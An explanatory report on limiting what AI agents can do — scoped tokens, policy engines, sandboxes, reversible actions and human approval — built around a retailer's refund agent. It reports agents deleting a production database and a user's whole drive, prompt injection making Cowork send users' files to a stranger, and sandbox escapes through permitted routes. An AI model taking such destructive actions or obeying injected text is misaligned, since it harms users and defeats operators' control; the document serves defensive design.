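The retailer can also make the token expire after ten minutes. Someone who stole it could then only refund one kettle to the customer who bought it, and only before the token expired, whereas someone who stole a permanent key to the refund account could take $2 million.

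Millstone and colleagues note that these standards help only if the service that issues tokens has access to the agent's assignment and every receiving system enforces all the limits in the token. If the payment system checks that the token allows refunds but doesn't check the $45 limit, the policy engine still has to enforce that limit.

### The token that deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that an AI agent had deleted the company's production database using a token he had created for adding and removing web domains (lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent was working on a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it deleted the live data.

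Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one could do anything. Railway (2026) says that the agent found a long-lived token for the whole account on a developer's machine. On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab lists four levels of access, the broadest being the whole account. Both could be right if the narrower tokens limited which parts of an account a program could reach, but not what it could do there.

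On either account, several ordinary limits on the token could have prevented the loss. A token that worked only in the staging environment couldn't have touched the live database. One that could change domains but not delete storage would have been safe even in the live environment. One that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it.

Railway's own safeguards also varied with how a deletion was requested. Someone who deleted a storage volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same instruction sent by a program deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS got its data back, which was lucky because its operators had no way to restore it themselves.

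A policy engine on the agent's tool calls might not have stopped the deletion. According to Crane, the agent sent the deletion request with curl, a general-purpose command for making web requests. The engine would have received a call to a tool that runs commands, with one long piece of text as its argument.

### Shell commands and mouse clicks

Rules about arguments work when each argument has a fixed meaning. For example, the engine can compare the amount in a refund call with $100. But a shell command can start any program on the machine, and its text may reveal little about what will happen.

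An operator who blocks every command containing the name of Railway's deletion instruction could still miss a deletion. The agent could put the instruction in a file called `cleanup.py` and then run the file with a command that contains only the harmless-looking filename. It could do this without intending to evade the rule, because programmers routinely put instructions in files. The engine could try to read the file too, but no general method can determine everything a program will do from its text.

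Labels don't solve this. SEAgent could label the shell as a highly sensitive tool, but it would then treat a command that lists files the same as one that deletes them. After the agent read untrusted material, an operator would have to block both commands or allow both.

Agents that control a screen have a similar problem. A click at the same position might close a window on one page and issue a refund on the next. Shi and colleagues leave such agents out of Progent's scope, and suggest that future rules could confine clicks to one region of the screen. That would help if the region always contained the same buttons, but web page layouts change.

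When Progent runs as a separate program between an agent and its external tools, it can't check calls to tools built into the agent.

An operator can replace a general tool with several narrow ones. An agent that only needs to restart a web server can have a tool that takes the server's name and can only restart that server. The support agent needs neither a shell nor a screen, so the retailer can leave both out. A coding agent can do very little without a shell, so its limits have to come mainly from the credentials it can reach and from isolating the code it runs.

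## Fitting permissions to the task, and the work that limits block

An operator can limit an agent to narrow tools and short-lived tokens only if the operator knows what the agent will need. But an agent is useful largely because nobody has to fix its steps in advance, so the operator can't list exactly which permissions it will use. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of agent developers, found that reducing risk often meant limiting the features that made their products agents, such as autonomy, adaptability and the use of tools.

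### Two good ways to settle one ticket

Suppose the retailer lets the support agent send replacements as well as refunds, and the customer with the cracked kettle, who would be satisfied with either, writes only "please sort this out". In one run, the agent looks up her order and refunds $45. In another, it looks up the order, checks the stock and ships a new kettle.

| Permission | Refund run | Replacement run |
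|---|---|---|
| Read order 1184 | Needed | Needed |
| Refund up to $45 | Needed | Not needed |
| Read the stock level | Not needed | Needed |
| Ship one kettle to the address on the order | Not needed | Needed |

Each run needs a smallest set of permissions, but neither set contains the other, so the ticket has no single smallest set. If the retailer grants only the permissions that both runs need, the agent can read the order but can't refund or replace the kettle. If it grants every permission that either run needs, a bad run can both refund the kettle and replace it.

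The retailer could grant both and have the policy engine withdraw one as soon as the agent uses the other. This works because someone anticipated both routes. A third run might try to file a damage claim with the courier, which nobody had listed. If the policy engine blocks that call and an honest run needed it, the block is a *false refusal*. The agent may still finish another way, so a false refusal doesn't always make the task fail.

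### One role for every task

The simplest approach is to give the agent a fixed role. This suits the support agent fairly well because its tickets are very similar, but it may suit an agent with more varied work less well. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that fixed permissions can omit access a task requires while granting unrelated access to sensitive material.

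*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant with a broad GitHub token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. But a token limited to those two would fail on the next task, fixing a broken build, because that requires writing code.

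A task-scoped permission avoids this by lasting for only one task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit with a spending cap. A cap of $500 doesn't mean that an agent asked to pay $100 may pay $499. Similarly, a permission fitted to the kettle ticket would allow a refund of at most $45, compared with the retailer's general cap of $100. If all 200 of a day's tickets were about kettles, the most the agent could wrongly refund would fall from $20,000 to $9,000. The hard part is deciding what each ticket needs.

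### Conseca: a policy written from the request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The policy model reads the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as the user's address book and file names. It doesn't read the contents of emails or files, where an attacker might have placed instructions. For each tool, the policy model decides whether the agent may use it and what the arguments must look like, and gives a reason in plain English. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy. If the code blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

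In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy allows an email only if it comes from Alice, goes to an address at work.com and has "urgent" in the subject. It forbids deleting anything.

Even this short policy can block legitimate emails and allow harmful ones. Its pattern is case-sensitive, so it would refuse a reply with the subject "Urgent: server down". It also doesn't restrict the body of the email, so the agent could send a colleague somebody else's salary if the subject contained the right word.

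### PAuth: permission for an exact amount

PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, derives the exact calls a task implies. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent passes it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program. It receives the task and the tool descriptions, but no outside data.
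3. Ordinary code keeps only the parts of the program that affect the payment. The result, called a slice, is a rule: the payment must go to Citi, equal the balance divided by four, and happen only if the balance is over $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signature and a record of where the figure came from.
5. The agent sends Chase a payment request with Citi's signed figure attached. Chase works out that a quarter of $1,200 is $300 and accepts a payment of exactly that amount.

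If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user. An attacker who has taken over the agent can't change the amount unnoticed, because the agent can't forge Citi's signature. The retailer could use the same method to tie each refund to a price signed by the order database.

The weakness is that a slice follows the plan the server's model wrote. If that model plans a refund in response to "please sort this out", an agent that ships a replacement would probably trigger a question, even though it is doing good work. Every service involved also has to read the task's text, which some users may not want.

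### Showing the agent fewer tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite faults in agents, which may keep permissions they don't need or fail to use tools they do need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) summarises AgenTRIM's remedy as restricting the tools the agent can see at each step.

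Iyer and Babu hide high-risk tools until a trusted check has authorised them. Their system first works out a route to the goal, and each tool has a record of what it requires and produces. For a request to answer Dana's email about a budget, the system shows the agent the search tool, then the reading tool, then the drafting tool. It reveals the send tool only after confirming the recipient from trusted data. The support agent's refund tool could likewise stay hidden until the order system had confirmed that the order belonged to the logged-in customer.

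If several routes lead to the goal, the filter picks the one with the lowest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{number of calls} + \lambda \times \text{total risk}.$$

A high-risk call adds 4 to the total risk and a low-risk call adds nothing. The operator sets $\lambda$, the penalty for risk. Suppose the agent could reach its goal with one high-risk call or with four low-risk ones. With $\lambda = 2$, the high-risk route scores 9 and the low-risk route scores 4, so the filter picks the low-risk route. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are 3 and 4, so it picks the high-risk call. But nobody has authorised that call, so the filter also hides it, and the task stalls. A smaller penalty for risk can therefore block more honest work.

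This method would also avoid offering both a refund and a replacement, because the filter follows one route at a time. But the filter would then choose between them, and it needs a precisely stated goal, which a request like "please sort this out" doesn't provide.

### MiniScope: the cheapest set of scopes

Applications that connect through OAuth usually offer a fixed list of permissions, called scopes, and some scopes include others. MiniScope chooses among them with an integer program, which finds the combination of yes-or-no choices with the lowest total weight. In a simplified version for the kettle ticket, the weights might be 1 for reading orders and stock, 3 for refunds, 3 for shipping, and 10 for full access to the shop. The program would reject full access, but reading plus refunds and reading plus shipping would tie at 4.

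*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. If it isn't, an arbitrary detail such as the order of the list could determine whether the customer gets a refund or a kettle. Scopes are also as coarse as the ordinary tokens that carry them, and a token might allow refunds without limiting the amount.

### Elastic least privilege: access at a price

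In October 2026, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa proposed letting the agent acquire permissions as it discovers that it needs them. It starts with a small *baseline* and can borrow more within an *envelope* set by its owner. A *ceiling* forbids some combinations entirely. Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills over time, and the agent can see the prices, so it can choose a cheaper route or return access early. The cost per minute is

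$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g\, w_g.$$

For each borrowed permission $g$, the weight $w_g$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier $s$ rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The example uses Meta's Rule of Two as the ceiling, so $s$ is 1.5 when the session has one of the three risky properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third property.

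In the example, an agent has to fix a broken build in a public repository. It has already read untrusted comments, so reading the code uses $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute. Write access would add a second risky property, and reading and writing together would use $3 \times (1+3) = 12$ units a minute. An agent that reads first, writes for six minutes and then returns both permissions uses 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

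The example also includes an attack in which an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before it runs short of budget, but the ceiling blocks its attempts to publish.

This ceiling would block every refund because the support agent has all three risky properties. Giving up the lookup permission wouldn't help, because the session would still count as having read private data. Parkinson and colleagues accept that legitimate work of this kind would need an exception approved by the owner, or a trusted way to hand cleaned-up data to a separate session. The retailer could pass only an order number and an amount to a refund process that never receives the customer's message.

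### Attacks stopped and work lost

| System | Test | Attacks | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks, five trials | Refused to forward emails on a planted instruction, except when the user had asked the agent to follow urgent emails | 12.0 tasks completed on average, against 14.0 with no policy |
| PAuth | 100 tasks and 634 altered calls | Sent all 634 to the user for a decision | 29 tasks needed a question in their original wording, none after rewriting |
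| Causal gating | 182 invented tasks and 240 attacks | None succeeded, or 25% if the attacker could forge authorisation | None lost at the default setting |
| Elastic least privilege | A simulation to illustrate the idea | No test results | No test results |

The tests are too different for these results to rank the systems. Conseca's test does show how refusals lead to failed tasks. Conseca refused some steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the simple agent in the test couldn't find another way. The agent completed about as many tasks (12.2) under a fixed rule that only forbade deletion, but that rule didn't stop the forwarding. It completed no tasks under a fixed rule against all changes. Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a single planted email and give no rate of successful attacks.

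With Conseca, the agent failed one in seven of the tasks it could otherwise do. At that rate, the retailer would send about 29 extra tickets a day to its clerks, which at $8 each would cost about $83,000 a year. The true figure would probably be much lower for routine refunds and a newer model, but a retailer should measure it before deciding that a policy is cheap.

In PAuth's results, a "blocked" call is one referred to the user, so the protection still depends on the user's answer. The rewritten tasks also supply details that the original requests left out. A request to "check and update my rent payment", for example, became one that named the scheduled payment and set it to $1,200. Users would answer fewer questions, but they or the agent would have to write more exact requests. The researchers replayed a correct run of each task before trying the altered calls, so their results don't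 measure how often a live agent would take a good route that the slice didn't cover.

Iyer and Babu tested the filter mainly with a simple program that followed every injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool. This is a stringent test, and seven real models gave the same result. But they wrote the tasks, the risk labels and the attacks themselves. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the filter blocked half of the tasks that needed authorisation.

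*SkillScope* (2026) covers agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It found excessive privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. Its conclusion reports an 88.56% reduction in actions outside the user's task and states that legitimate tasks still finished, but gives no figure for lost work. An operator can't judge a limit by the reduction alone, because switching the agent off would also prevent all such actions.

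### When a model writes the limits

Having one language model write the limits for another seems circular, because the policy model can also vary between runs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* classifies Conseca's policies as non-deterministic, although ordinary code enforces them. The retailer might submit the same ticket twice and get two different policies. If the policy model omits a necessary permission on 5% of tickets, ten a day lead to a false refusal. If it adds an unnecessary permission on 1%, two a day carry extra risk. Replacing the policy model could change both rates.

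A fixed ceiling written by people, like the fixed rules that can override Progent's drafts, contains most of this problem. Let $C$ be the calls that the ceiling allows and $G_i$ the calls that the model's policy allows for ticket $i$. The policy engine should accept only calls that are in both:

$$P_i = G_i \cap C.$$

Every $P_i$ lies inside $C$, so the worst loss under a generated policy can't exceed the worst loss under the ceiling. The retailer should therefore calculate its blast radius from $C$ alone. The generated policy still lowers the expected loss by removing access that most tickets don't need. But the ceiling doesn't block harmful calls that fall within it.

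Another remedy is to let the policy model read only trusted input. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents by fixing a limit for the whole task before any repository text or tool output arrives. But the untrusted material may contain the information needed to set the right limit. If a user asks an agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the policy model has to set the limit without reading the email.

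Trusted input can also be less safe than it looks. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can contain a malicious instruction. As with Progent, the retailer can't trust the customer's message, so its policy model would have to work from the order record and a ticket category.

Even a policy written from clean input can be open to attack. *Extending the Formalism* describes how an agent under an attacker's influence could predict what the policy will allow and then reach a harmful result through calls that each look harmless.

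An agent may need more permissions partway through a task. Progent handles this by requiring a person to approve any increase, but Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases just to get on with their work.

Sharma and colleagues argue that errors by PAuth's translating model are nearly always harmless, because a mistaken rule would match a mistaken call only by coincidence. This is convincing for random errors, but the agent and the server's model might misread a task in the same way, especially if the agent and server use the same model. In Anthropic's example of an ambiguous request to delete emails, both might plan to delete all 1,270, and the call would match the rule. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm.

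### How limits loosen

Limits that block honest work create pressure for exceptions. In December, the retailer might raise the refund cap to $250 for expensive presents. In February, it might let the agent read every order at an address, because families share accounts. In April, it might add a courier-claims tool during a strike. Each change makes sense, but if nobody reverses them, the agent ends the year with far more access than anyone would have granted at once. This gradual build-up is called permission creep. If the retailer also raised the daily total to match the new cap, the most the agent could refund in a day would rise from $20,000 to $50,000.

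A smaller version of this problem can occur within a single task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and maintaining least privilege for as long as a permission lasts. A token for a $45 refund may be appropriate at 9 a.m., but if it still works at 5 p.m., the agent has had hours of access it didn't need.

Expiry dates are the simplest remedy. If the December exception ends automatically on 10 January, somebody has to make a case for keeping it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest much shorter periods for borrowed access, such as 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

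Usage logs can show which permissions the agent no longer needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They propose regular reviews to find permissions that the agent keeps borrowing, which could be added to its baseline, and permissions that it never uses, which could be removed. The owner decides, because frequent use may show that the agent needs a permission but not that it is safe to hold all the time.

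The length of the review period matters. If one ticket in 1,000 requires a particular permission, the chance that none of a week's 1,400 tickets uses it is

$$0.999^{1{,}400} \approx 25\%.$$

A weekly review would therefore find the permission unused about one week in four, and removing it would soon cause a false refusal. Over 30 days, the chance of it going unused falls to about 0.25%. Logged use doesn't prove that a permission is needed either, because agents sometimes choose a more powerful tool than the task requires.

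After a model swap, the old logs still describe the previous model's behaviour. The new model may settle most kettle tickets with replacements where the old one gave refunds. The retailer should check whether each exception is still needed, and remove those that only made up for the old model's weaknesses. It should also review the calls that the policy engine refuses when old tickets are replayed. Some will be refused because the ticket needs more access, and others only because the new model takes a different route. If the retailer widened the limits until the refusals stopped, it would be fitting the permissions to the new model's behaviour instead of to what the tickets require.

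## Sandboxes, network limits and actions that can be undone

Permissions fitted to a task help only if the policy engine can interpret each call, and it often can't once the agent writes its own programs. Suppose a hotel that bought 300 kettles sends the retailer a spreadsheet of the damaged ones, and the support agent writes a short program to match the list against the order. A sandbox limits what the program can do while it runs, so predicting its behaviour matters less. The same limits apply whether harmful code comes from a bug, a misreading by the model or an attacker's text in the spreadsheet.

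### Files, processes, network and secrets

For the hotel's spreadsheet, the retailer could set four kinds of limit.

- **Files.** The program can read the spreadsheet and a copy of the order, and can write only to one scratch folder. A shortcut in that folder could point somewhere else, so the sandbox has to work out where a shortcut leads before it checks whether access is allowed.
- **Processes.** Any program that the first one starts is under the same limits. This deals with the harmless-looking `cleanup.py`, because the sandbox applies to what the file does when it runs, whatever its name.
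- **Network.** The program has no connection by default. If it needs one, its traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list.
- **Secrets.** Passwords and keys stay outside. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the sandbox contains only a limited credential. A proxy outside checks each request to the code store, for example to make sure that it changes only the permitted branch of a project, and then adds the real key.

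Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file and network limits have to be used together. Without network limits, an agent that has been taken over could send private keys to an attacker. Without file limits, it could alter system files to escape the sandbox and get network access.

It also matters which tools the sandbox covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools and connected outside tools still run directly on the user's machine. Covering those too requires running all of Claude Code inside a sandbox or virtual machine. The support agent has a similar gap, because its refund tool works through the payment system, so even perfect isolation of the spreadsheet program would leave the worst day's refunds at $20,000.

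A sandbox can also start without the settings its operator wrote. Anthropic's separate sandbox program falls back on strict built-in limits if its settings file is missing, so according to its documentation, starting without errors does not prove that the user's settings loaded. The retailer can test its sandbox by running a program that tries to open a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address, then checking that both attempts fail.

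### Anthropic's three arrangements

In May 2026, Anthropic compared the isolation it had built for three products with different users. Its chat service claude.ai runs code in a container, which has its own files but normally shares the core of the host's operating system. Anthropic adds gVisor, a layer that handles the container's requests to that core. Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, within limits that the operating system enforces. Claude Cowork, a product for office work, used a virtual machine with its own operating system on the user's desktop.

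| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork (as of May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code can reach | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers, and nothing on the user's machine | Files it may read, and a project folder it may change, with no network by default | The folder the user has shared and a settings folder |
| What the user must judge | Nothing about the code | Whether a shell command that needs an exception is safe | Which folder to share, but no shell commands |
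| What it costs | Time to start a container, and no lasting workspace | Very little delay, but it depends on the developer's skill and attention | Time to start a whole virtual machine |

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change, nearly every shell command and every network connection. Sandboxing let the agent do most of its work within set limits without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%. Fewer prompts help because people who see many pay less attention to each.

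The 84% figure comes from Anthropic's internal use, and the company's announcement doesn't give the number of users or the method of counting. The figure also measures interruptions rather than harm. The prompts that were eliminated mostly concerned commands that could affect only the project folder, so a wrong answer to one of them would have mattered less, though it could still have mattered a lot to a developer with a week of unsaved work there.

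A process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, so a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click could let a command run without them. The first version of Cowork had no such process because the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, where nothing could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the user couldn't use Cowork at all, even to find out what was wrong. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It considers the effect on security minimal.

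Anthropic advises matching the isolation to the user's ability to judge what the agent is about to do. A developer may know whether a deletion command is safe, but the retailer's clerks probably don't, and its customers shouldn't be deciding. A temporary container on the retailer's server seems the best fit for the support agent. The retailer can discard it after each ticket so one customer's spreadsheet doesn't end up in another customer's run.

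### Two ways out through permitted routes

In 24 of 25 runs of an internal Anthropic exercise, Claude carried out a harmful request that an employee had pasted in. The safeguards around the model rely heavily on what the user wants, and they had nothing unusual to detect because the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and the network would have worked. A file limit would have stopped Claude from reading the credentials, and a network limit would have blocked the transfer regardless of who asked for it.

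Twenty-five runs of one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate. Even if Claude had refused 24 times, the remaining run would have sent the credentials. After the exercise, staff posted the prompt in Slack for discussion. Somebody pointed out that several internal agents read Slack, so they added a marker to the thread to show whether any agent had acted on the prompt.

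An outside report on Cowork showed that a file with hidden instructions could make the agent send the user's other files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The sandbox was working as designed. Its network limits allowed the transfer because Anthropic's own address was on the approved list, and Cowork can't work without it.

Anthropic now describes an approved address as a "capability grant", meaning that approval covers every function available there. Its fix was a proxy that passes on a request to that address only if the request belongs to the user's own session. The retailer could make the same mistake with its courier. If it approves the courier's address for parcel tracking, and that address also accepts delivery changes, the agent's code may be able to redirect a parcel. The retailer should approve only the tracking function or put a narrow tool in front of the address.

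### How a boundary can fail

Sandbox software has faults. As of May 2026, widely used components such as gVisor and the software that runs virtual machines had proved dependable for Anthropic. The approved-address proxy that failed was one Anthropic had built itself, so it advises other companies to be wary of building their own components.

Standard components can fail too. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI used a previously unknown Linux flaw to get Cowork out of its virtual machine and into the files on a Mac, and that Anthropic has since made Cowork run in the cloud by default. Agents being tested in 2026 also reached real outside systems because the testers had misconfigured the boundaries.

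A trusted program outside the sandbox may also do damage even when the sandbox's boundary holds. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes how Pillar Security found this weakness in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, where the agent only had to write a file that other software later ran. Suppose the retailer's sandboxed program saves a list of kettles to refund, and its trusted accounts software imports the list and pays every line. Those payments never pass through the refund tool or its $100 limit. The retailer should treat any file from the sandbox as untrusted input and apply the same payment rules to it.

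If a coding agent such as Claude Code can write to the files it loads its settings from, it could add instructions that run without a sandbox the next time somebody starts it. Anthropic's sandbox program automatically blocks the most dangerous of these files. On Linux, however, it builds the list of blocked files only at launch, so the list doesn't cover anything the agent creates later. The documentation recommends reviewing the writable folders after each unattended run.

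Isolation also makes it harder for a company's security staff to see what the agent is doing. Many companies run monitoring software on every computer, but Cowork's virtual machine shows up in that software as a single process, with the activity inside it hidden. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. So a virtual machine can reduce the damage from each run but also allow more bad runs to happen before anyone notices.

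Willison (2026) complains that suppliers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He considers Anthropic's account a welcome exception.

### The drive that Antigravity erased

In November 2025, a Greek photographer and graphic designer who gave his name as Tassos M was using Antigravity, Google's new coding agent, to write a program for sorting photographs. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the agent deleted everything on his D drive. When he asked whether he had ever given it permission to delete the drive's contents, the agent replied that he had not, and that a command meant to clear the project's cache had targeted the whole drive. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026) dates the deletion to 27 November.

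The account comes from Tassos M and from the agent's output. Google told The Register only that it was aware of the report and was investigating. But the details are plausible, and Tassos M partly blamed himself. He had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking, and he thought the product's designers shared the blame.

A file limit would have prevented the loss. If the agent could have changed only the project folder, a command to delete the drive's contents would have failed or, at worst, deleted only that folder. Turbo mode would then have been much less risky.

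The loss was also harder to reverse because the agent's command bypassed the Recycle Bin, where Windows normally moves deleted files. Similarly, the agent at PocketOS deleted the database by a route that Railway's undo option didn't cover. Operators should check that an undo option exists and that it works for the route the agent uses.

Most of the photographer's files survived because he had copies on another drive, but a drive that stays connected is a poor backup if the agent can write to it too.

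A newer model doesn't remove this risk. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case from August 2026 in which Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files left by other agents. Fable began a safety review of the script. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched to Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8, which ran a test that deleted 700 GB of data, including a week's work. If the test had used dummy files in a sandbox, no real data would have been lost, whichever model ran it.

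### What it takes to undo an action

An agent can have permission to do something that nobody can reverse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats permission and reversibility as independent guarantees, so an operator has to check both. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

1. Somebody has a full record of the earlier state.
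2. Whoever needs to restore it can already do so without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

PocketOS's deletion failed the second condition because only Railway's staff could recover the data. The support agent's change to the address on an order meets all three conditions only if the order system keeps the old address, the agent's operator can restore it, and the courier hasn't yet received the new one.

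Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions in a five-level scale. R0 covers reads, and R1 covers changes that can be restored exactly. R2 covers changes that can be restored except for a small difference the operator has agreed to accept. Destructive actions inside a closed system are R3 by default. R4, the least reversible level, includes sending content to outsiders, and their software also assigns it to any call it doesn't recognise.

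They applied the scale to 536 real tools and put 115 (21.5%) in R4. These labels are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool at a less reversible level. The true share of R4 tools could therefore be higher, but this kind of review can't establish whether it is.

The software normally asks for approval of any action at R2 or above. Waghmare and Sufi calculate from recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs that a version which also tracks what the agent has read would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, the retailer's clerks would get about 315 questions a day. It would be better to change the actions so that more of them are easy to undo.

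### Granting the version that somebody can reverse

For many jobs, the retailer can give the agent a weaker permission that is nearly as useful.

| Instead of | The agent could have | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to a shared folder | Read-only access, or permission to write but not delete | With write access, it may replace a good file with a bad one |
| Sending emails | Saving drafts | A clerk sends a bad draft |
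| Changing live records | Proposing a set of changes that somebody can inspect first | The changes look right but aren't |
| Immediate refunds | Refunds that wait before payment | Nobody notices in time |
| Permanent deletion | Hiding the record for 30 days | The retailer needs it on day 31 |

Cowork offers the folder permissions in the first row, including one that allows writing but not deleting. Railway's website already offered staged changes, which take effect only when the user deploys them. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says Railway aims to make destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

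*Cordon* (Chen, 2026) applies staging to a whole task. The system makes reversible changes in a shadow copy, holds outgoing actions in an outbox, and checks them all together before releasing any. In the kettle ticket, the outbox might contain a $45 refund, an order for a replacement and an email promising both. Each would look fine by itself, but a check of the whole outbox could catch the duplication, provided somebody had written a check for that kind of duplication. The method works less well when the agent needs the real result of one action before it can choose the next.

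Delays are simpler, but they have to be longer than the time it takes somebody to notice a problem. Suppose the payment system holds every refund for $h$ days, and a bookkeeper discovers the fault after $d$ days and cancels all the refunds still waiting. With the daily limit of $20,000,

$$\text{loss} \le \$20{,}000 \times \max(0,\ d-h).$$

If the bookkeeper checks once a week, a two-day delay reduces the worst case from $140,000 to $100,000. A seven-day delay would reduce it to zero, but every honest customer would wait a week for their money. Checking every day with a one-day delay would also reduce it to zero, and customers would wait only a day. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions can also be too short, because someone who deletes a rarely used archive on Friday evening may not miss it until Monday.

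Backups need to be inaccessible with the agent's credentials. Railway keeps its own off-site copies in case of fires or hardware failures, whether or not the customer has set up backups. But Abdelwahab explains that the agent's deletion also spread to the records of PocketOS's backups, so the backups looked unavailable to the customer. Railway now delays deleting backups too. The retailer could keep nightly copies of its order database under a separate account that the agent cannot use, and practise restoring them.

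Restoring an old copy can also erase later work. Suppose the agent wrongly edits the returns policy at ten, a clerk adds a paragraph at eleven, and a manager restores the nine o'clock version at noon. This removes both the agent's mistake and the clerk's paragraph. In the file tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring the whole file always lost such later work. Merging the versions kept it when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

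Software for undoing agents' mistakes is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other data over long periods, found some way of rolling back in only 27 of 435 works. Reversing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, was rarer still. Some systems record a compensating action for each outside change, such as cancelling an order that the agent placed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that one of these systems works only if the compensating action exists and succeeds. It would not succeed if, for example, the agent had sent a refund to a thief and could only ask for the money back.

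### Sent emails and disclosed data

Some actions can't be undone. The retailer can send a correction after a bad email, but the customer has already read the first one, and the retailer may have to honour any promise in it. If the agent posts a complaint publicly by mistake, deleting the post doesn't make its readers forget it. Backups can restore lost data, but they can't take back data that a stranger has copied.

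*Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before an agent acts, so the operator can restore the earlier state. It claims this only for systems the operator controls, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside them. The support agent could hold each email in an outbox for ten minutes while ordinary software checks the recipient and looks for other customers' details. After that, the retailer can't recall the email. If revealing an address could put someone in danger, the limit on lookups is still the safer control.

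## What human approval and the model's own restraint add

A support agent limited to $100 per refund can still issue a $100 refund it shouldn't, and no backup can recall an email that a customer has read. An operator can make such mistakes rarer by having a person or a second model review the agent's actions, or by instructing the agent or training its model to be more careful. These protections lower $p$, the chance that a run does harm, but they don't shrink the blast radius.

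### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates can't establish whether people read the prompts before approving them. If 1% of prompts concerned a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and somebody who never read a prompt would approve 100%. Claude Code's users refuse more often than the perfect reviewer in this example, presumably because they also turn down actions that are safe but unhelpful.

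A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who approves it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at risk, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for automatic review, which a low refusal rate supports. Low stakes don't explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Fatigue may explain it, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

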